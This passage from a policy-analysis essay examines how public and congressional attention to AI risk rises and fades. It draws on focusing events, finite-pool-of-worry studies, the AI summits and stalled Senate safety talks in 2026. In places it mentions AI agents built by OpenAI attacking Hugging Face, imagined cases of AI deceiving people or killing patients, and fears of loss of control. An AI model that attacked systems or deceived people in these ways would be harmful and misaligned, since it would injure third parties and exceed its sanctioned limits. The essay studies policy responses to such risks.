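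The Oil Pollution Act took about 17 months, roughly six times as long as the example's 12-week window. Either attention to oil spills lasted unusually long, or members of Congress kept negotiating after most of the public had moved on. The example also assumes attention falls to zero, but the measured curves level off above that, so a bill that needs little attention could still advance long after the headlines have gone.

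### AI events from 2023 to 2026

ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022 brought AI to a mass audience. In *Winning and losing with Artificial Intelligence*, Rauchfleisch, Suarez and colleagues (2025) treat the release as a focusing event, although it did no sudden harm and so fits Birkland's definition poorly. They collected 3.8 million tweets about ChatGPT by 1.6 million users up to 1 February 2023. That averages about 60,000 tweets a day, but fewer than two and a half per user over the nine weeks.

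Programmers and other technical workers tended to join the conversation early and approve of ChatGPT, while people who write for a living joined later and were more sceptical. Few early enthusiasts changed their minds, so the conversation became more critical mainly because sceptics joined it. The share of posts expressing worry about AI could mislead in the same way, since it might fall only because people with other interests had joined.

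The best-known warnings came soon afterwards. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of powerful technologies, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. More than 30,000 people signed it, according to *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026). Two months later the Center for AI Safety released the one-sentence statement on extinction. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public strongly supports it.

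Roussel and colleagues take these statements, together with polls, as signs that people increasingly see loss of control as costly. The polls are weak evidence of a rise because they asked different questions. About 60% of respondents supported a pause in 2023, and 64% of Americans in 2025 wanted no superintelligence until it was demonstrably safe. Two of the seven authors work with the Future of Life Institute, which organised two of the three statements. Signatures and polls also don't measure attention. Estimating a half-life for the pause letter would require weekly counts of stories before and after it, like those for Newtown.

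Fading alarm could matter even after governments reach an agreement. In one model, two states can each race to build superintelligence or pause, and racing is assumed to carry a 15% risk of catastrophe. Pausing suits both states only if they think losing control would be harmful enough, and the harm required is greater when the winner gains more. If alarm faded after a treaty, a government's estimate of the harm could drop below that level, and racing would look attractive again. Fading attention need not lower the estimate, though, since people can go on believing in a danger they seldom think about.

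News coverage of AI seems to come in bursts. *Setting the AI Agenda* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2024) cites a finding by Xian and colleagues that English-language stories on generative AI spiked around technical breakthroughs and policy debates, and that stories on regulation and security rose at the same times. It also cites a study by Nguyen in which 47% of AI-focused articles explicitly discussed risks, though mentions of risk declined in 2020 and 2021. Interest in AI's risks had therefore faded at least once before ChatGPT.

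In Sweden, the debate about AI became more concerned with risk, but extinction did not become its focus. Bruinsma and colleagues read 74 newspaper opinion pieces about AI from 2000 to October 2023 and found more emphasis on near-term risks from 2022 onwards. Academics wrote 31 of the pieces and politicians 14. The numbers are small, but they suggest that the pause letter could be famous abroad without changing what Swedish politicians wrote about.

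The events of 2026 came much closer together than the earlier warnings. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview appeared in the spring. In July, agents built by OpenAI attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and about nine weeks later, in September, Amodei and others called for slower AI development. The extinction statement and the superintelligence statement had been almost two and a half years apart.

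The attack fits Birkland's definition best, because it was sudden and harmful and had an identifiable victim. But the victim was a technology company, and most voters had no reason to feel that they might be attacked too. An open letter has no victims and is closer to the expert warnings that Downs placed in his pre-problem stage.

Attention to AI risk may move in cycles that return to roughly the same level after each event, or each quiet period may be a little busier than the one before. Official attention gives some support to the second pattern. The Senate's interest in 2023 led to a working group and a report, and then faded. By the end of 2026, the House had an AI caucus, several states had AI laws, and Congress had three serious proposals on frontier AI.

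Polling on public concern does not show a rising baseline between events, since the share of voters who thought AI could get out of control barely changed between August 2025 and October 2026. Congressional aides were also no more hopeful about an AI law in April 2026 than in 2023, though that was before the July attack. December 2026 is too close to the autumn's events and the midterms to count as a quiet period, so a rising baseline would be easier to recognise after several months without a major incident.

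Using the invented numbers from the worked example, if the July attack and the September calls had each added 100 points, attention would have fallen below 25 around Christmas. A bill that needed ten weeks would have had to be ready by mid-October to finish by then. In early December, one of the three proposals was still a discussion draft.

### Would a warning shot change policy?

Some people who work on AI safety hope that a small disaster, which they call a warning shot, will persuade governments to act before a large one. Soares (2022), in *Warning shots probably wouldn't change the picture much*, argued that a warning shot would achieve little, citing Covid-19 as evidence.

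Nate Soares told colleagues in early 2021 to treat pandemic policy as a rehearsal for AI. Covid-19 had killed millions of people and cost trillions of dollars, yet governments had not agreed to ban gain-of-function research, which can make viruses more dangerous in order to study them. He thought a ban should have been easier than restricting AI, because only a few researchers wanted to continue the work, whereas AI companies have enormous sums at stake. If governments could not manage that, he saw little reason to expect them to respond sensibly to an AI accident.

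Soares considered two objections. One was that AI might need only modest help from governments, in which case their failures matter less. The other was that advisers who understood the danger might have been too junior during the pandemic and would have more influence in twenty years. He had some sympathy with the second, but doubted that good advisers make much difference.

Several commenters thought Soares had generalised too much from one case. One listed sensible or at least forceful government responses to other threats, including the September 11 attacks, the Y2K bug, unsecured Soviet nuclear weapons and asteroids. A British commenter had found it fairly easy to influence pandemic policy. A defender of Soares answered that AI is a harder problem than any of these, so governments would have to do better than they ever had.

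Covid-19 is also a poor test of how governments react to a sudden accident. It was slow and global, and experts had expected it, so it was not a focusing event by Birkland's definition. A sharp, local accident with an obvious cause might produce a quicker response, as the Exxon Valdez spill did. But Soares can reply that oil companies had less to lose from safer tankers than AI companies would from a halt to development.

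In line with the worked example, another commenter with experience of American politics says that campaigners outside AI often expect a major law to take six to ten years and many failed attempts. The campaign to let Medicare, the US health programme for older people, negotiate drug prices took eight years and $100 million. If AI laws need similar preparation, an accident can help only a campaign that has already done most of its work.

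Other writers doubt that people would recognise a warning shot. An AI system that tries to deceive someone and fails may look like a funny bug, which its developer then fixes. In one imagined case, an AI system kills patients in intensive care, and the first reports attribute the deaths to a power cut at one hospital and a faulty update at another. By the time investigators find the cause, much of the public has lost interest. These writers propose explaining the danger in advance so that people can interpret an accident when it happens.

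Some of these problems did not apply to the July 2026 attack, since nobody could mistake it for a harmless chatbot error. Still, polls held steady, so it doesn't seem to have persuaded many new people. This may be because most voters already thought AI could become dangerous, and an attack on a technology company did not make the danger seem more urgent than the price of food.

Soares was right that an incident of this size would not quickly produce a binding federal law. Five months is too short to tell whether one will follow, because Congress took more than three times as long to legislate on oil spills. A reply to his post also suggested that a warning shot might lead AI companies to slow down without any change in the law, a possibility he gave less weight. The September calls to slow down fit that possibility better than they fit the idea that nothing would happen, though they do not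 show that companies will slow down.

Alarm can also push policy the wrong way. The Soviet Union's launch of the Sputnik satellite in 1957 made Americans want to develop technology faster, and the annual budget of the US National Science Foundation tripled by 1959. People sometimes cite this as proof that shocks move governments when forecasts don't. A frightening AI system could also make a country want to speed up, if voters and generals mainly noticed how powerful it was. The Senate's 2023 working group on AI wanted money for AI development as well as for safeguards.

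## Whether rival crises crowd out AI risk

Alarm about a danger can fade because people get bored or because other news displaces it. When Senate leaders explained in 2026 why an AI bill might stall, they cited a tight timeline and everything else that was going on. The claim that other crises crowd out AI risk can mean three things. People may have a limited capacity for worry, so that a voter who becomes afraid of a war becomes less afraid of AI. Alternatively, only their attention may be limited, so that she reads less about AI during the war but fears it as much as before. The strictest version is that attention is always fully used, so any issue that gains attention must take it from another.

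Limited attention doesn't imply the strict version of crowding out, in which all the attention a crisis gains comes from other issues. If a war leads someone to follow the news for 45 minutes a day instead of 30, she can spend 15 more minutes on the war without spending less time on AI.

### A finite pool of worry

The Association for Psychological Science's *Understanding the Disconnect on Global Warming* credits the phrase "finite pool of worry" to the psychologists Patricia Linville and Gregory Fischer, writing in 1991. The psychologist Elke Weber applied the idea to climate change. In *Experience-Based and Description-Based Perceptions of Long-Term Risk* (2006), she warned scientists that frightening people about the climate could lower their concern about other risks, "as if people had only so much capacity for worry".

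Her main evidence came from farmers in Argentina, who planned a season's crops twice and each time rated, from 0 to 10, how much they worried about politics, the weather and climate, the cost of supplies and crop prices. The second time, they also received a forecast of bad growing weather. Their worry about the climate rose and their worry about politics fell, although nothing political had changed. In both rounds, farmers who worried more about politics tended to worry less about the climate, with correlations of about −0.5.

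The farmers may have rated other problems lower only because they were comparing them with a bigger worry. After a forecast of bad weather, a farmer might lower the rating of a tax dispute from 7 to 5 without worrying about it any less. Weber also mentions that Americans' concern about the environment and civil liberties seemed to fall after the attacks of 11 September 2001, which is harder to explain as an effect of the rating scale.

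### Zhu's zero-sum theory

The strict version of the crowding-out claim comes from research on the news. Zhu (1992), in *Issue Competition and Attention Distraction*, described agenda-setting as a zero-sum game in which one issue rises at the expense of another. An American network newscast had about 22 minutes for 12 to 15 stories. Survey respondents who could name as many important problems as they liked named four or five at most on average. Cable channels were adding hours of news, but Zhu doubted that this would lead audiences to care about more issues, and he thought the audience's limit mattered most.

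He modelled the weekly change in an issue's salience as recruitment minus defection. With a single rival, the model is

ΔP = b(M × Q) − c(N × P)

P is the share of the public who name the issue as the country's most important problem, and Q is the share who name the rival. M and N are the amounts of news about the issue and the rival. All four values come from the week before, and b and c measure how strongly news changes people's answers. News about the issue leads some people who had named the rival to name the issue instead, and news about the rival has the opposite effect.

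P stops changing when the two terms are equal, which happens when P/Q = (b/c) × (M/N). If b and c are equal and a war gets ten times as much coverage as AI, ten times as many people will end up naming the war. An issue that only 3% of people name has few of them to lose, because the second term is small whenever P is small. A war would therefore hold back concern about AI mostly by displacing news coverage that might have led more people to name it. In the polls, AI would look like an issue that had never risen, so this kind of crowding out is very hard to detect.

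Zhu tested the model on the US federal deficit, the Gulf conflict and the recession between June 1990 and April 1991, using polls, the front page of the New York Times and three evening newscasts. People's concern shifted between the war and the deficit. War news gained ground after Iraq invaded Kuwait in August and again during the military build-up, and deficit news gained ground around the government shutdown in October. However, news about the war or the deficit made people more concerned about the recession. Zhu's explanation is that reporters kept speculating about how the war or the deficit would affect the economy.

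Zhu counted four of his six relationships as fitting the theory, but only two of those four were statistically significant. The remaining two of the six were significant in the wrong direction. He had 16 polls for 48 weeks, so he estimated at least two-thirds of his weekly opinion figures from polls in other weeks. Asking people for the single most important problem also produces some competition automatically, since anyone who switches to the war has to stop naming the deficit. Zhu warned that the three issues made up only 40% of answers, and that totals can't show whether the same individuals changed their minds.

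### What happened when Covid-19 arrived

The pandemic allowed a much better test, because a huge new worry arrived suddenly for reasons unrelated to people's older worries. Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19 on UK climate change*, surveyed the same 1,858 British residents in April 2019 and in June 2020, three months into lockdown.

Beliefs about climate change hardly changed. Of the four measures of how serious people thought it was, three showed no significant change. The fourth, its seriousness for "you and your family", fell by 0.10 on a five-point scale. Respondents became very slightly more convinced that climate change was real and caused by humans. Asked which was the bigger threat to the world's future, 55% chose climate change and 33% chose Covid-19. As threats to the UK's future, the two were almost level.

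Attention to the climate fell over the same period. In nearly 124 million tweets sent from the UK, the share containing the word "climate" dropped by more than half, from 0.145% in the year before March 2020 to 0.064% in the following months. About 1.5% contained "covid".

A third of the original sample didn't answer the second survey, and the questions measured how serious and real people thought the problem was, which isn't quite the same as how anxious they felt. School climate strikes and Australian wildfires were also in the news between the surveys and might have raised concern enough to hide a drop caused by the pandemic. Evensen and colleagues doubted this, because only about 3% of respondents said they or a family member had taken part in the strikes, while the pandemic had disrupted everyone's life. They suggested that climate change had become a "permanent member" of many people's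 pool of worry. Earlier research had found that concern about climate change fell during the 2008 recession, when the issue was less familiar.

In *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry*, Sisco, Constantino and colleagues (2023) tested worry and attention separately in the United States, Italy and China. As attention to and worry about Covid-19 increased, attention to climate change fell but worry about it did not. An early poster on the project, *A Finite Pool of Worry or a Finite Pool of Attention?* (Sisco, Constantino and colleagues, 2020), described the data: about 15,000 survey responses from six cities collected between December 2019 and August 2020, about 5,000 from a representative US sample, 17.6 million tweets and 82,000 news articles.

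A table in the supplement to the preprint *A Finite Pool of Worry or a Finite Pool of Attention?* gives the size of the effects as the change in people's answers for each one-unit rise in the logarithm of daily Covid-19 cases.

| Threat | Worry about it | Thinking about it |
|---|---|---|
| Economy | +0.06 | +0.06 |
| Jobs | +0.06 | +0.06 |
| Climate change | +0.01 | −0.01 |
| Terrorism | No clear change | −0.02 |

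Attention to climate change barely moved in either direction in the surveys, so the case for limited attention rests more on the tweets and news articles. Attention to the economy rose along with attention to the pandemic in the surveys, on Twitter and in the news, just as war news raised attention to the recession in Zhu's data. A new crisis seems to draw attention away from unrelated issues and toward issues that people connect with it.

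In the US sample, each extra point of worry about Covid-19 was associated with about half a point more worry about climate change. That comparison is between people, so it could reflect anxious people worrying more about everything. But Sisco and colleagues also found that when the same person became more worried about Covid-19, their worry about climate change tended to be higher too, whereas a fixed pool of worry would make it lower.

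*Climate Anxiety in Perspective*, a review of young people's worries, calls the evidence mixed and cites research in which worry about the climate fell during the pandemic or armed conflicts. The larger studies still suggest that people's attention is much more likely to be limited than their worry, at least for a danger they have known about for years.

### Prices and the war with Iran

The Covid-19 studies suggest that a war would make people talk less about AI without making them less afraid of it. Polls fit the prediction about fear, since the share of American voters who thought AI could endanger humankind held steady into October 2026, when the war with Iran was one of voters' top issues.

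It is much harder to say whether the war took attention from AI. AI ranked well below the war and the cost of living in the autumn of 2026, but it might have ranked just as low without the war. The simplest sign of displacement would be a fall in attention to AI when the war began. The polls that rank AI against other issues mostly give one reading each, from different lists, so it is hard to trace a change across them. The only trend available is in the share of voters who name data centres as the top problem, and that share has risen. An open-ended question asked every month would be a better test. If fewer people named AI when the fighting started and more did when it eased, the war would be the likely cause.

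The cost of living is even less likely to have displaced AI, because it is always near the top of the list. A permanent rival can explain why AI stays low on the list, but not why its position changes. Some concern about AI may also be counted as concern about the cost of living, if news about data centres or lost jobs makes people worry about money. AI would then be adding to concern about the cost of living, as the Gulf War did to concern about the recession in Zhu's account.

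The best evidence that other crises crowded out AI risk in Congress is what its leaders said, and they had reasons to say they were busy. A committee cancelling an AI hearing to deal with war funding would be stronger evidence. In November the Senate found time for its bill on federal permits and data-centre costs, a subject close to AI, so the more serious competition for AI risk may come from other AI issues.

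### Data centres and jobs

Issues within a single subject can compete for attention. In *Redirecting the Focus of the Agenda*, Jang and Park tracked Twitter, blogs and online news for four months after the Sewol ferry sank off South Korea in 2014, and found that attention to one target of blame displaced attention to another. The ferry stayed in the news, but the focus of blame kept changing. AI could also stay in the news while coverage shifts from loss of control to electricity use.

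Data centres stir the most public feeling. WSHU reported that nearly three-quarters of voters in the autumn Quinnipiac poll opposed an AI data centre in their community, including 85% of Democrats, 76% of independents and 55% of Republicans. In the midterms, voters passed more than 40 ballot measures to restrict data centres, according to Crowell & Moring. These measures also gave people a way to act, since a town can refuse a building permit but can't vote on whether a company in another state trains a more capable model.

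Legislators have taken up voters' concerns. A bill from Senator Mark Warner would require data centres to disclose their energy and water use and would tie their tax benefits to efficiency, and a House bill would make them pay the full cost of the power they need. Proposals on jobs include a fund for retraining workers and a commission to study how AI will affect employment. None of these proposals would require developers to test whether people can switch off their models.

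Anger over data centres can also help the case for acting on AI risk. William Lawrence won a House seat in Michigan after building his campaign on opposition to a local data centre, and he also called for a pause in AI development. In September, Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill that would ban the release of superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a federal safety agency exists. The Senate's permitting bill came out the same month, so the data-centre fight didn't prevent a proposal on loss of control. But advancing a bill takes far more time than introducing one.

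A risk can receive a smaller share of the attention paid to a subject and still receive more attention in total. Suppose members of Congress spend ten hours a month on AI, four of them on loss of control. Anger about data centres then raises the total to thirty hours, six of them on loss of control. Loss of control has fallen from 40% to 20% of the time spent on AI, but legislators are spending 50% more time on it. Anyone who measured only the share would conclude that data centres had crowded it out.

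Passing a law on data centres might crowd out action on AI risk more than debating them does. Weber describes a "single action bias", in which people who worry about a risk take one step against it and then stop, because that step relieves the worry. Farmers who feared global warming changed their irrigation, insured their prices or lobbied the government, but hardly ever did more than one. She studied individuals, so applying this to Congress is a guess, but a senator who has voted to protect her constituents' electricity bills from AI companies can truthfully tell them that she has acted on AI.

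Campaigners can try to keep one issue from crowding out another by tying them together. *Large-scale decrease in the social salience of climate change* recommends presenting global threats as connected, so that climate change doesn't lose attention with each new crisis. This is easier for AI campaigners, because the same few companies train the models and pay for many of the data centers.

### The Nvidia scandal

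The clearest case of one AI issue taking over Congress began five days before the midterms. Lau and colleagues recount that on 29 October the New York Times reported that US intelligence officials had concluded a former executive at one of Nvidia's big customers was a Chinese intelligence asset with a close relationship to Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive. Huang acknowledged an affair, resigned on 12 November and returned 11 days later, after President Trump lobbied the board.

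The government responded quickly. On 16 November the Commerce Department issued an interim rule to close a loophole that had let Chinese developers rent restricted chips through data centres abroad, and a week later it put the customer, Megaspeed, and six other Asian companies on its trade blacklist. A Republican committee chairman released records showing that the department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers. House Democrats began investigating the commerce secretary, and committees in both chambers scheduled Huang to testify in early December.

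The first binding change on chips took 18 days, but almost five months after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, no federal law bound frontier developers in response. Part of the reason is that the Commerce Department could act on chips under powers it already had, and lawmakers had four chip bills to draw on for the defence bill. The chip scandal also gave Democrats a way to attack the administration, which keeps a story in the news.

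It's less clear that the scandal set back AI safety. In the same month the House gained its AI safety caucus, and Lori Trahan was strengthening her bill. The two issues would have competed for hearings in December and a place in the defence bill. On 18 November Crowell & Moring said Congress might restrict chip exports in the lame-duck session, and discussed the frontier safety bills as business for the next Congress. But the safety bills weren't ready in November, so chip restrictions may have taken a place that no safety bill could have used.

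Some legislators may also see chip limits as AI safety work because the limits slow Chinese developers. Chip limits could reduce the risk from Chinese systems, but those in the defence bill place no safety duty on American companies, which build the most capable models.

### Talk of extinction and talk of present harms

Some critics of AI companies argue that concern about AI extinction crowds out other problems. When AI scientists and executives warned of extinction in 2023, these critics replied that speculation about the far future was distracting people from harms AI was already doing, such as biased decisions, false information and lost work. A June 2023 editorial in Nature was titled "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today".

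In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich report three preregistered survey experiments with 10,800 participants. Participants read headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society or emphasised its benefits. Headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophe without making them less concerned about immediate harms. Participants were much more concerned about immediate harms to begin with.

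This is strong evidence against a finite pool of worry about AI, and it agrees with the Covid-19 studies, but it is weaker evidence against the critics. People can read a few headlines in a minute and raise one rating without lowering another. Much of what the critics feared concerned politicians and regulators, who do have to choose, since a committee can't use the same meeting time for both extinction and facial recognition. Testing this would require counting the hearings, staff hours or clauses in laws given to each issue before and after 2023.

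News coverage measures attention more closely, and it gives the critics little support. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) analysed 16,312 English-language articles about harms from AI, published in 27 countries between January 2022 and October 2024. About half (50.6%) covered risks to society, including lost jobs and political deception, and 32.9% covered legal risks and risks to people's rights, such as privacy and discrimination. Only 7.2% covered existential risks, even though the period includes the extinction statement and the Bletchley summit, when one would expect existential risks to distract most from other harms.

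A language model sorted the harms to produce these figures, and it put 14.6% of a test sample into a plainly wrong category. That error rate matters for a category as small as 7%. The study also covered only articles that weren't behind a paywall. And present harms might have had even more coverage if nobody had mentioned extinction.

In *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025), the same team looked more closely at six countries. In the United States, 37.3% of the articles covered socioeconomic and environmental harms, 31.1% covered malicious use and 20.0% covered failures and limits of AI systems. The last figure isn't directly comparable with the earlier 7.2%, because the category includes chatbots with weak guardrails as well as human extinction. Within it, left-leaning outlets wrote mostly about weak guardrails and right-leaning outlets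 mostly about extinction.

News coverage was a poor guide to what became politically important. Environmental harm appeared in only 1.9% of the articles in the 27 countries, about a quarter as many as existential risk. Two years later, voters were passing dozens of measures against data centres, while no bill on superintelligence had become law. This was probably because people had by then seen the data centres and their own electricity bills.

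Governments can also deal with both kinds of harm at once. President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump later rescinded in full, required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government. It also told agencies to act on discrimination, privacy and workers' rights. Because one order covered both sets of rules, they did not have to compete for a place.

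### The summits from Bletchley to New Delhi

Each summit in an international series on AI gave safety less prominence than the one before, so safety appears at first to have been crowded out. At Bletchley Park in November 2023, 28 countries and the European Union signed a declaration that frontier AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". More than 100 civil society groups and trade unions complained at the time that the summit was neglecting people AI was already affecting.

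The themes of the Seoul summit in May 2024 were safety, innovation and inclusivity. The summit still made progress on safety, as 16 companies promised to publish frameworks for managing severe risks. France called its summit in February 2025 the AI Action Summit, and President Macron used it to announce €109 billion of investment. India held the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi a year later and organised it around people, planet and progress.

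The Seoul summit comes closest to an example of crowding out. Nobody there argued that safety mattered less, but the hosts added two more themes to a short meeting. In Paris, US Vice President JD Vance said he had come to talk about AI opportunity rather than AI safety, and he criticised "hand-wringing about safety", which suggests opposition rather than a lack of time. Neither the United States nor Britain signed the Paris statement, but Britain declined partly for the opposite reason, since its government said the text did not deal adequately with the harder questions about national security.

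The summits also got longer, from two days at Bletchley to a planned five in New Delhi. If time had been the constraint, the extra days should have brought safety back.

A simpler explanation for the change is that different people were deciding. By February 2025 voters had replaced the American and British governments that signed at Bletchley. The host country also sets the agenda, and a government that wants investment and better public services from AI will naturally put those first. Few individuals need to have changed their minds. The British government kept its AI Safety Institute but renamed it the AI Security Institute, and said it would concentrate on dangers such as cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons and would not focus on bias. It therefore kept part of its work on severe risks and dropped some of its work on present harms, the opposite of what a shift away from safety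 would suggest.

The Trump administration later gave AI safety more attention in a busier month. In September 2026, with a war to end and midterms five weeks away, the president signed the voluntary accord in which AI companies accepted outside auditors. Since Paris, AI agents had attacked a real company, and the heads of the AI companies had begun asking to slow down.

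## Election timing

On 29 September 2026, the day President Trump signed his voluntary accord with the AI companies, the Senate's talks on a binding AI safety law were stalled, with the midterm elections five weeks away. Elections could have held up a law in several ways. Voters may reward politicians for relief after a disaster but ignore their efforts to prevent one. Politicians may discount benefits that will arrive after their next election. Campaigning also takes legislators out of Washington, leaving fewer weeks to pass laws, and this is the only one of these problems that a longer session would fix.

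### Voters reward relief and ignore prevention

Natural disasters are a good way to measure what voters reward, because no politician chooses when they happen. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, Healy and Malhotra (2009) studied US counties in the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. They divided federal disaster spending into relief, such as payments to farmers who lost their crops, and preparedness, such as flood control. They estimated whether the president's party gained votes in counties that had received more of either in the three years before an election. They compared each county with itself over time and allowed for national swings, so counties that always vote for the same party would not distort the result.

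Raising relief spending in a county from $1 to $10 a person increased the vote share of the president's party there by about 0.77 percentage points, or roughly one extra vote for every $27,000 spent. Preparedness spending had no detectable effect on votes, even when a president started and finished a project within one term.

Increasing preparedness spending by 1% over two election cycles cost about $6.7 million and cut disaster damage in the next cycle by about $49.4 million, so each dollar saved about $7.37 in four years. Because prevention keeps working after that, Healy and Malhotra also added up the savings from all future cycles, reducing them by about a third per cycle to allow for interest and wear, and arrived at about $15 for each dollar. Yet between 1985 and 2004 the federal government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and only $195 million on preparedness.

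The $15 is an average over the projects the government chose to fund, and the next project on the list would probably save less. The vote estimates cover only presidential elections. The same analysis of Senate races produced results too imprecise to support a conclusion.

Relief paid in the final year before an election had about the same effect on votes as relief paid over three years, which didn't support the idea that voters remember only the last few months. Large prevention projects won no more votes than small ones. Voters seemed to care whether the money went to them personally. Relief paid to individuals won votes, while relief spent on shared needs, such as clearing debris, did not.

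This is discouraging for AI safety laws. An audit of a frontier model gives voters no money, and if it prevents an accident, they don't notice. A law that lowers electricity bills near data centres is much closer to a relief payment. But AI rules would take little from the federal budget, so voters might judge them differently from spending on levees. The benefit of AI rules is harder to demonstrate, though. Floods happen often enough for economists to estimate what prevention saves, but nobody can calculate a figure like $15 for a catastrophe that has never happened.

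Voters sometimes pay for prevention after a disaster elsewhere makes a danger vivid. In 2006, the year after Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans, 64% of California voters approved $4.1 billion in bonds for flood defences. The measure won 67% in Los Angeles County, although most of the money would be spent elsewhere. In late 2006, 30% of New Orleans residents put repairing the levees and pumps among their top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008, only 2% of the city's voters named flood protection as their top concern. The first question allowed two answers, so the real drop in concern was probably smaller.

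Prevention can also win votes if people notice it. In the late 1990s the federal disaster agency gave 57 communities grants of $500,000 or $1 million through Project Impact, which involved local businesses and residents in preparing for disasters. Between 1996 and 2000, the change in the Democrats' vote share was 1.9 points more favourable to them in counties with grants than in other counties. Healy and Malhotra consider this only suggestive, because the counties might have differed in other ways. They also think airport security may have received too much money after the attacks of September 2001, because every passenger sees it.

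### Benefits that arrive after the next election

The best-known theory of how elections distort the timing of policy is the economist William Nordhaus's "political business cycle", which he proposed in 1975. It assumes that lowering unemployment today raises inflation, partly in later years, and that voters judge a government by its record so far. Nordhaus (1989) predicts that governments will fight inflation early in the electoral cycle and stimulate the economy as the next election approaches. It also predicts that the country will end up with high inflation because the political system has a short horizon. Economists have tested the theory for decades without reaching a clear verdict.

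A safety law's costs come before its benefits, the reverse of a stimulus. Suppose a law costs 12 units in its first year and prevents harm worth 4 units in each later year. Its total benefits equal its cost by the end of the fourth year. If legislators counted only what happened before their next election, a House member who faces voters after two years would oppose the law because its benefits by then would be only 4, while a senator with a full six-year term would support it because its benefits would reach 20.

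By this reasoning, the best time to pass a costly AI law is soon after an election, which in the United States means early 2027. The date the law takes effect matters too. Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect 18 months after passage, so if Congress passed it in March 2027, companies would have to comply from September 2028, two months before the presidential election. If it passed in June 2027, they would have to comply from December 2028, after the election. Some legislators might find the later date easier to vote for, although it would delay the law's protections.

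Elected governments sometimes accept costs now for later gains. In *Governing for the Long Term*, the political scientist Alan Jacobs (2011) studies when they do so and identifies three hurdles. Voters have little attention to spare, so imposing costs on them for a distant benefit is risky. A policy's long-term effects are hard to predict. Interest groups often prefer policies that shift costs to someone else, which makes long-term bargains hard to strike.

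Jacobs compared pension reforms in the United States, Britain, Canada and Germany. Such reforms can require workers and employers to pay more now to fund pensions decades later. Canada raised contributions in the late 1990s, years before its pension fund would have run out. Jacobs calls the American reforms of 1977 and 1983 "investment as last resort". By early 1983 the US pension system was months from being unable to pay full benefits. Congress then raised the retirement age, but the increase first affected people about two decades later, long after most of the legislators who voted for it had faced their last election.

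A modest AI law should carry less electoral risk than a pension reform, because workers notice a deduction from their pay and would hardly notice a rule about audits. But the problem it addresses is much harder to predict. Actuaries can estimate how many people will draw pensions in thirty years, since those people are already alive, while experts disagree about whether AI will cause a catastrophe. In *Policy making for the long term in advanced democracies* (2016), Jacobs points out that democracies vary substantially in their willingness to invest in long-term goods. They all hold elections, so elections can't be the whole explanation for the neglect of long-term problems.

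### The Senate talks of 2026

In 2026 the most likely route to a federal AI safety law was a bill that Majority Leader John Thune, commerce committee chairman Ted Cruz and the Minnesota Democrat Amy Klobuchar were negotiating. According to Roll Call, it built on a bill that Thune and Klobuchar had got through committee in the previous Congress.

Scheduling had already delayed AI bills in that Congress. Axios' *Senate Commerce leaders splinter on AI* (2024) reported in July 2024 that the commerce committee had repeatedly postponed its markup, the session for amending and voting on bills, because of "policy and scheduling conflicts". Cruz had filed dozens of amendments, which could take hours that other senators did not want to spend. One would have replaced a bill authorising the government's AI Safety Institute with a ten-year moratorium on rules taken from President Biden's executive order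 on AI. The committee eventually approved a group of AI bills, but Maria Cantwell, its chair at the time, later said they "kind of got stuck in the lame duck", according to IAPP's *US Senate hearing gives a preview of AI on Cruz control*.

By June 2026 politicians were already planning around the midterms. Semafor's *AI lobbying intensifies around unlikely deal* reports that when a reporter asked Cantwell whether Congress could pass an AI law that year, she answered "It's June". It also reports that many Democrats preferred to wait until after the election, when they might have more control over the final law. A party that expects to win has a reason to delay even if it thinks the problem is urgent.

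The three senators still came close to an agreement in the summer. Newsquawk's *US Senators Thune (R), Cruz (R) and Klobuchar (D) were close to proposing a bill* relays a report that disagreements with Anthropic had put the bill on hold. Anthropic wanted the law to require public disclosure of risks and objected to giving the Commerce Department a continuing power to seek and obtain injunctions. Cruz was reportedly aiming to mark up AI bills on 29 July but had not scheduled a markup, according to IAPP's *Congressional stalemates take wind out of US digital policy sails*.

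In early September Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and warned that the race between AI companies to build self-improving models could lead to human extinction. Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, reported on 10 September that senators from both parties might introduce a bill as early as the following week. LaCasse, in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*, wrote that people close to the talks said Coxon's resignation had largely motivated the bill, which they saw as the only realistic chance to pass an AI safety law before the midterms.

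The three senators were already negotiating in July, so the resignation can't have started the talks. It probably revived them, and the senators could move quickly because they already had much of a bill. Other pressure came at the same time. OpenAI urged congressional offices on 9 September to pass a safety law, and the July attack on Hugging Face was still in the news because Senator Josh Hawley had opened an investigation into it.

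The revival lasted about a day. On 11 September, Gold's *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* reported that senators disagreed about how far the bill should go. According to Reuters' *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*, they were considering a "duty of care" that would require developers of the most advanced models to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. The negotiators hoped to let the government block the release of unsafe models and let companies challenge those decisions in court, but they hadn't settled how much power the government would have. The bill would also have stopped states from enforcing some of their own AI laws.

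The negotiators had little time to settle these questions. Reuters reported that the House would sit for only one week before the election and the Senate for three. On 15 September, according to Roll Call, Republican senators held their policy lunch without discussing AI regulation in depth, although industry leaders had called for a slowdown days earlier. The next day Everett and Gold described the window before the midterms as "essentially shut".

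On 29 September, Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that Cruz and Klobuchar expected no committee action before the election. Cruz said "we don't yet have bipartisan agreement on that bill", so any markup would have to wait for the lame-duck session. He said this frustrated him.

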